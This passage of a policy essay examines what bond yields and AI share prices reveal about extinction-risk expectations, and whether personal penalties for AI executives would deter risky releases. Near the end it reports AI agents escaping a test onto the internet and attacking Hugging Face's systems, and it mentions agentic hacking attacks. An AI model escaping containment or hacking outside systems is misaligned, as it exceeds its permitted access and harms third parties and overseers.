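People might also save to secure a larger share of the wealth that AI creates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI eventually does all the work, and each household receives AI workers in proportion to the wealth it holds when the technology arrives. Every household saves more to get a larger share, but none gets one because the others save more too.

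In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition, even though all this saving might be expected to lower them. Owning capital brings a claim on future AI workers and lending money does not, so lenders demand a high interest rate to make up for it. The extra capital earns less and less from production. The model leaves out extinction, so even a 10% interest rate would not prove that investors feared it.

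Faster growth might also leave interest rates unchanged. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. Chow and colleagues mention two cases in which growth would not reduce people's desire to save. In one, people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In the other, new products keep appearing, so an extra dollar remains as valuable as ever. Extinction risk would still raise interest rates in both cases, so high rates would be a better warning of extinction than they are in the simple formula.

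### What happens when a new AI model comes out

If investors expected better AI to bring either extinction or much faster growth, long-term interest rates should rise when an impressive new model appears. The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds instead fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall seems to have begun before the releases, perhaps because outsiders had early access to some of the models.

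To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked 5,000 random sets of dates, keeping the number in each year the same. After adjusting for the many maturities they tested, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time for a window of 30 trading days. The evidence is therefore suggestive but not overwhelming.

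The pattern is clearer when the releases are divided into good and bad news about AI progress, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict when the first general AI system will arrive. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases after which the typical forecast moved earlier, but not around the 13 after which it moved later. For the 17 releases, chance would produce a result this extreme less than 1% of the time with the shorter window and 4% of the time with the longer one.

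Andrews and Farboodi then interpret the fall in yields with a model much like the formula above. They estimate that the combined contribution of δ and γg fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release. With γ = 2, this corresponds to a fall of 0.049 points in expected yearly growth, a fall of 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, or a mixture of the two. The extreme outcome could be extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters, because M is zero in both cases.

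Added up over 30 releases, these estimates imply that the annual probability of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 percentage points. It must then have started at 2.93% or higher, which amounts to about 59% over 30 years, and few bond investors can have believed that in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find the estimates surprisingly large and call some of the model's assumptions implausible.

Financial markets can also show that changes in the chance of extinction do not fully explain changes in bond prices. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day lose the same percentage of their value if extinction becomes more likely, so the ratio of their prices should stay the same. Around the releases, this ratio changed for bonds with about nine or more years to run, possibly because investors changed how much inflation they expected.

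Long-term rates have risen overall. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day windows around AI releases, the four estimates used in the paper fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points. News about government deficits explains only about a fifth of the rise, and news from the central bank explains none of it.

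A Reuters columnist argued in May 2026 that spending on AI, which Goldman Sachs expects to reach $7.6 trillion over five years, is helping push up bond yields. This could be true even if yields fall when new AI models are released, because companies borrow and build all year.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Bond investors might expect AI to speed up economic growth but not expect to benefit themselves. In a later model by Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to consume less. Maresca's two models therefore give opposite predictions, depending on how people expect to share in the gains.

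The owners of AI might also save most of what they earn. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to capital owners, who save a larger share of it as they get richer. If W is their wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake, the long-run interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

With ρ = 4%, the rate falls from 4% to 2% as θW rises from zero to 1. But Caballero finds that the rate rises during the boom, while companies are investing heavily, and falls only later. This timing fits a fall in yields on very long bonds better than on short ones, whereas Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell at short maturities too.

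A third possibility is that AI makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and, if investors fully priced it in, lower yields by about 70 basis points. On that estimate, a tiny improvement in expected growth would be enough to lower yields by ten basis points. However, if investors thought the debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change.

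The result may also depend on which models the researchers count. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, including 23 of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the closed releases, rose by about the same amount around the open ones, and hardly changed on average. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved similarly around both kinds, so investors may care less about the technology than about who will profit from it. But when Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, they still found that yields fell after good news, though with less certainty.

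All of these explanations could be partly right, and any of them could hide a growing fear of extinction. If a new model lowered yields by 0.2 points because rich people were expected to save more, and raised them by 0.1 points because investors became more afraid of dying, researchers would see only a fall of 0.1 points.

### AI shares as insurance against AI

Some people may buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. In Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a household worries about a sudden leap in AI that would make the economy 50% larger but halve the household's share of it, so the household would consume 25% less. With γ = 4, an extra dollar would then be worth about three times as much to the household, and AI shares would pay out when it needed the money. In Chen's main example, the leap more than triples the dividends of AI companies and raises those of other companies by only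 20%.

The household wants to insure itself fully, but it cannot buy founders' private stakes or shares in companies that do not exist yet. It buys the AI shares it can get, which pushes up their price. The table shows share prices as a multiple of yearly dividends, for different yearly chances of a leap and different chances that the leap kills everyone.

| Yearly chance of a leap | Chance that the leap means extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
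|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

In this model, extinction risk reduces the premium on AI shares because it makes them less valuable as insurance, not because investors are penalising AI companies for the danger. Every leap that ends in extinction replaces one in which AI shares would have paid unusually well, so the survivors are less likely to need the insurance. The same discount applies to all AI shares, including those of a developer that took no risks.

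Chen had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from an outline and a set of automated tests, then corrected a handful of errors by hand. In a preface, Chen warns that one proposition, about when a household would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written because it holds only without extinction risk. The share prices in the table do not depend on that proposition. Chen also notes that the AI should have treated consumption after extinction as undefined instead of zero. With γ above 1, zero consumption implies that a dollar is infinitely valuable, when in fact a dollar has no value if no one is left to spend it.

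The model is deliberately simple, and high AI share prices may have other causes, such as large expected profits. But if hedging does explain part of the price, people who buy the shares because they fear for their jobs are making it cheaper for AI developers to raise money.

### Share prices and safety

A general fear of extinction should lower share prices across the whole market, but so might a boom. For a share whose dividends grow as fast as consumption, and ignoring the extra return that investors want for bearing risk, the price is about

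1 / (ρ + δ + (γ − 1) × g)

times the yearly dividend. With ρ = 1%, γ = 2 and growth of 1%, the price is 50 times the dividend. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would lower it to 25 times, and so would a rise in growth to 3%, because people who expect to be rich place less value on future dividends. If γ were below 1, faster growth would raise the price instead. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' study likewise finds that AI has a large effect on interest rates but an ambiguous one on how much more shares return than safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern around the releases in the US stock market as a whole, or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia.

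A high share price for an AI company means investors expect it to pay well if they are alive to receive the money, or that they want its shares as insurance against AI. It is not evidence that the company is unlikely to kill them. Investors also can't tell from share prices which of two developers is more likely to cause extinction, unless the more dangerous one is also more likely to cause harm that people would survive and punish.

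Investors may even penalise a developer for being careful. Suppose two developers would each be worth 100 with no risk of extinction, but are each worth 90 because the risk is 10%. One gives up a tenth of its profits to halve the risk. Its value falls to 85.5, while its rival's rises to 95. A founder with a fortune in the careful company's shares would be 5% poorer on paper, but their chance of dying in the catastrophe would fall from 10% to 5%. For someone who already consumes 100 times the average, the added safety would be worth far more than the lost wealth, whether γ is 1 or 2.

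## Making executives personally accountable

Investors have little reason to penalise one AI developer more than another for a risk of extinction, but the law can punish the person in charge. Although limited liability protects an owner's fortune from the company's creditors, it does not protect an executive from a fine, a ban or a prison sentence for their own actions. New England bankers took more risk once the law protected part of their household wealth, so exposing executives to larger losses might make them more careful.

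### What an executive can lose

| Penalty | What triggers it | Most it can take | Who else might bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred pay | Misconduct or heavy losses before the pay is due | The pay still owed | The employer, by raising other pay |
| Clawback | Usually wrong accounts, sometimes misconduct | Pay already received | Nobody under the US rule for listed companies |
| Pay held as company debt | Bankruptcy | The amount owed | Nobody, unless the employer has put the money in a protected fund |
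| Fine | Breach of a rule | The legal maximum | The employer or an insurer, unless the law forbids it |
| Ban from the industry | A finding that the person is unfit | Future earnings and control | Nobody |
| Prison | A criminal conviction | Years of freedom | Nobody, though insurance may pay for lawyers |

The executive in the earlier example has savings of 10 and an option with a strike of 100. They would take a project that either raises the share price from 100 to 110 or makes the share worthless, unless failure were certain. Suppose the company also owes them 20 in deferred pay, which they lose if the project fails. They now have 30 without the project, 40 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails. With logarithmic utility, they accept only if the chance of failure is below about 21%. If the company would enforce the forfeit only half the time, they accept a chance of failure of up to 34%, and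 if it would enforce it one time in ten, up to 72%.

Pay held as debt puts the manager in the creditors' position. In the earlier example of a company with assets of 100 and debts of 80, a manager with 1% of the shares gains on average from the wasteful venture. A manager who also holds 1% of the debt has a claim to 1% of the company's total value, so the venture lowers their average payoff from 1 to 0.75. Pensions that a company has promised but not set money aside for are debts of this kind. Chenyang Wei and David Yermack found that when American companies first had to disclose these pensions in 2007, bond prices rose and share prices fell at companies that owed their chief executives a lot. Investors apparently expected those companies to take less risk.

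Losing money matters much less to someone who is already very rich. The founder who consumes 100 times the average, with γ = 2, has a utility of 6.99 out of a possible 7. Taking half their fortune would lower it to 6.98, or by about 0.14%. Ten years in prison out of the 40 they have left would lower their utility over those 40 years by 12.5%, if a year in prison is worth half as much to them as a year of freedom. Fines would therefore do little to deter this founder, and the prospect of more money gives them little reason to take risks. A ban might deter them if they mainly want power or to be first, but it would have to take away their shareholder votes as well as their job.

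### The British regime for senior managers

The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016 in response to the financial crisis. It covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms.

1. The firm gives each important responsibility to a named senior manager and records it in a statement of responsibilities.
2. The firm checks that the person is fit for the job and asks a regulator to approve them. This is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.
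3. The manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in their area.
4. If a breach happens, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it has to prove that they were responsible for that area and failed to take reasonable steps.

Parliament originally meant to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the requirement before it took effect. Separately, a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail commits a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, though nobody appears to have stood trial for it.

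The regulators have punished few senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the writer of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to check that a supplier was ready for a computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. TSB itself paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much. In 2025 a tribunal upheld Staley's ban from senior financial jobs because he had let Barclays send the FCA a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

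A small number of penalties could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators struggle to prove cases. In a 2020 PRA review, the large majority of firms said the regime had improved people's behaviour, though they were answering their own regulator.

Firms complain mostly about paperwork. Employees who rank below senior managers but could cause significant harm need a certificate of fitness, which their employer must renew every year. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), large firms describe thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents call the certificate a formality. Aiming to halve the burden of the regime, the government now plans to take the certification rules out of legislation and let the regulators write lighter ones. Firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting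 for approval.

These changes need an act of Parliament. Most of a first set of smaller changes, set out in the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026), took effect on 24 April 2026. Waiting for approval is probably not a great obstacle, since the FCA says it already decides 94.7% of applications within two months.

The reforms keep the duty to take reasonable steps, and most of the 58 respondents to the Treasury's consultation wanted less bureaucracy without less accountability. A minority worried that the changes would weaken accountability or let firms appoint unsuitable people under pressure from their parent company. The consultation is good evidence of what the regime costs firms, but it does not measure how much misconduct the regime has prevented.

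British regulators have also considered making one senior manager responsible for AI. Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability* reports that the feedback opposed this, so the responsibility stays with whichever manager's area uses the AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that a committee of MPs wants the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. All of this concerns banks and insurers that use AI, and does not make anyone at an AI developer a senior manager.

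### Clawbacks and responsible officers in the United States

Under American securities law, executives can lose pay they have already received if their company's accounts turn out to be wrong. A 2002 law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission recover a year's bonuses and share-sale profits from the chief executive and chief financial officer if misconduct led to the error. A newer rule, which companies have had to follow since late 2023, covers all executive officers of listed companies and does not require misconduct. It applies to pay from the previous three years. If an executive received a $10 million bonus and the corrected accounts would have justified only $6 million, the company must recover $4 million. The company may not reimburse the executive or pay for insurance against the loss.

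This rule hardly increases what an executive can lose, because it only returns them to where accurate accounts would have left them. It also covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it excludes a founder's ordinary shares and stock units that vest because the founder stays. Together, these make up nearly all of what Anthropic's founders hold. A reckless release of an AI system would not trigger the rule if the accounts were correct.

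Companies' own policies can go further. John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, gave up more than $40 million after employees opened fake accounts for customers (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Clawback provisions*, 2016). A regulator later banned him from banking for life. By 2013 about 60% of the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index had some clawback provision.

But companies rarely use clawbacks. Between 2004 and 2019, American companies corrected their published accounts 6,736 times, and 500 of these cases involved alleged misconduct. Researchers could match only 15 corrections to a clawback by the company. Even if all 15 were among the 500, the rate would be 3%. If the executive in the first example had only a 3% chance of losing their deferred pay, they would accept up to a 90% chance of failure.

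The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets courts punish executives themselves instead of reducing their pay. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes two cases, from 1943 and 1975, in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done. Officers could be convicted without committing the act or even knowing about it, but they could defend themselves by showing that they had been powerless to prevent it. In the 1975 case, rats had got into a warehouse belonging to a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, and the chain's president was fined $250. Penalties can be harsher now. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

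This doctrine is stricter than the British regime in one respect, because a British regulator must show that the manager acted unreasonably. It is also much narrower, because courts have applied it mainly to food, drugs and similar dangers to public health. Congress would have to make some conduct by AI developers a crime before the doctrine could apply to their executives.

### Whether personal penalties change behaviour

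Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, found that companies' share prices became less volatile when they had clawback provisions, because managers invested and borrowed more cautiously. The result held under three statistical methods, including one that compared similar companies with and without clawbacks. But companies chose whether to adopt these provisions, and whatever was already making a company more cautious might also have led it to adopt one.

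Zhang's *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions* reports a similar fall in risk at 228 financial firms. The data run from 2007 to 2012, when many financial firms became safer after the crisis anyway. Both studies also measure ordinary business risk, so they are weak evidence of how an executive would treat a small chance of killing everyone.

Managers may respond to a penalty by changing only what triggers it. Chan and colleagues (2015) found that after companies adopted clawbacks, chief executives cut spending on research and other discretionary items, which raises reported profits without breaking accounting rules. An AI developer that feared penalties for failed safety tests could similarly choose easier tests.

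Fear of punishment can also stop people from reporting mistakes, so American aviation rewards pilots for reporting theirs. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA usually avoid a fine or suspension for it, unless there was an accident or a crime. The exception preserves some deterrence, while investigators learn about many small errors they would otherwise miss.

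Personal liability can also drive away good candidates. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Nielsen (2021) found that an Indian law increasing company directors' liability deterred people from serving as independent directors. If the people most worried about liability are also the most careful, a severe rule could leave AI companies run by people who are more willing to take risks. Founders are less likely to leave than outside directors, because founders would have to give up a company they control.

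### Which AI laws reach individuals

The main AI safety laws passed so far punish companies. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider can in principle be an individual, but the Act does not make executives liable for what their company does as a provider.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires yearly independent audits. The three laws have nearly identical enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only a state's attorney general can seek the civil penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In Illinois, these are up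 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Several federal bills would go further.

| Law or bill | Status | Penalty for the company | Penalty for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None for executives |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois law | Law | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | None for executives |
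| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Up to ten years in prison for defying an emergency order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, September 2026 | "Corporate death penalty" | Up to 20 years in prison |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill, October 2026 | Criminal and civil liability for hacking | Possibly prison |

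The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop building, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully violated the order, or directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A founder with $20 billion in shares would lose that much from a 0.005% fall in the share price, so only the prison term is likely to deter them.

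For nearly everything else, the bill fines only the developer. If an executive arranged for a knowingly false safety report, the company would pay the fine. However, federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something important, punishable by up to five years in prison. That law could cover false reports to the government under the bill, though the bill does not mention it.

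The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish anyone who tried to get around its pauses and prohibitions with up to 20 years in prison. Senator Bernie Sanders' office compares this sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (*Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*). It was unclear how much support the bill would get when Sanders announced it (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

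Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act after a series of attacks by AI agents on other organisations' computers. Existing American law may not make clear who is liable for such attacks (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The bill would make a developer liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Murphy said that executives could go to prison, but it is less clear how a prosecutor would connect a particular executive to a failure by the company.

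A named officer would make that connection easier. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require each developer to name someone responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. It would penalise developers for knowingly false statements but protect those that corrected their own mistakes in good faith, which should reduce the temptation to hide mistakes. The proposal does not specify what would happen to the officer if the developer ignored its framework. Under rules like the British ones, a regulator could fine or ban the officer, but only if it proved that the officer had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

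Other proposals would change only the company's liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed would instead protect developers from liability for some disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, Fortune reported in April 2026.

### An accident, a near miss and extinction

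Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital network and 200 patients die. Investigators can examine the company's records, survivors can testify, and a court can punish an executive even if the company has too little money to compensate the victims. Slabe, who helped introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, notes that officers there can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a worker's death. A similar law for AI would give executives much more to lose personally, provided prosecutors could show what the executive should have done differently.

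A near miss is harder to punish because it may cause little harm. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue. Two legal researchers whom Slabe cites concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

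Slabe proposes a new corporate crime. A company would be guilty if its AI caused enough harm, unless it could prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. This would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence. But a contained attack might fall below the threshold for harm, so the law might not cover the incidents that give the most useful warning. The FRONTIER Act would at least require a developer to report within 72 hours that it had lost control of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

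The threat of a penalty would not deter an executive from risking extinction, because the executive would be dead and nobody would be left to impose it. The table shows what the different penalties could do in each case.

| Penalty | Survivable accident | Near miss | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of deferred pay or company debt | Likely if the company fails | Only if the pay contract covers it | None |
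| US clawback rule | Only if the accounts were wrong | Only if the accounts were wrong | None |
| Prison for causing harm | Possible | Unlikely | None |
| Fine, ban or prison for breaking a safety rule | Possible | Possible | Possible only beforehand |

In the last row, unlike the others, the penalty depends on what the executive did, whatever happened afterwards. For example, the founder with γ = 2 will come second unless they skip a safety test. Skipping it would bring them unlimited consumption and first place, and first place is worth 1% as much to them as a life of unlimited consumption. It would also add a 0.5% chance of extinction, but that is below their cutoff of 1.1%, so they skip the test.

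A ten-year sentence for skipping the test would change an executive's mind if they expected at least a 5% chance of conviction, because everyone survives in 995 cases out of 1,000 and a court can still convict them. The same sentence for causing extinction would not change their mind. If first place were worth 10% to them, the chance of conviction for skipping the test would have to be about 70%, which few prosecutors could promise.

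### The case for punishing earlier conduct

The economist Baker (2026) argues in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* that AI executives need to face a real risk of prison if they fail to keep their models under control. The comparison works because the police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone. A court only has to decide whether the driver was over the limit, not how likely the driver was to kill someone. Similarly, a court would not need to agree on the probability of extinction to decide whether a developer ran a required test, told the truth about the result, or obeyed an order to stop.

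Personal penalties could also make it easier for people inside a company to refuse to go along with a release they think is unsafe. An employee may not be able to persuade a determined founder, but the officer who has to sign the safety report might refuse if signing a false one could send them to prison. *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) would reserve personal consequences for executives who knowingly put the public at risk. That would spare those who make honest mistakes, but it would also give executives a reason to avoid learning about risks. Requiring safety tests would remove much of that incentive.

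A company could also name an officer who has no real power and let them take the blame. The defence of powerlessness would protect that officer in an American court, but it would not by itself convict the founder who overruled them. The rule would work better if the person who makes the final decision to release a model also had to sign for it. At Anthropic, whose seven founders together control most of the votes, even that might not identify everyone with real power over the decision.

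Severe penalties also give power to the people who enforce them. Baker does not trust President Trump's Justice Department to prosecute AI companies in the public interest, and expects that after a major incident it would threaten prosecution to extract money. State prosecutors could act instead under some laws, though the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own safety reporting and audit rules. American law would also be hard to enforce against an executive in another country who decided to gamble.

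The rules also don't cover a leader who is honest about a dangerous choice. Suppose they run every required test, truthfully report a 10% chance of extinction, and release the model anyway. They have complied with the rules, so a court could punish them only if the law also set a limit on the risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce block the release, and a leader who defied that order would face prison. But the Secretary would have to believe the 10% estimate and act before the release.
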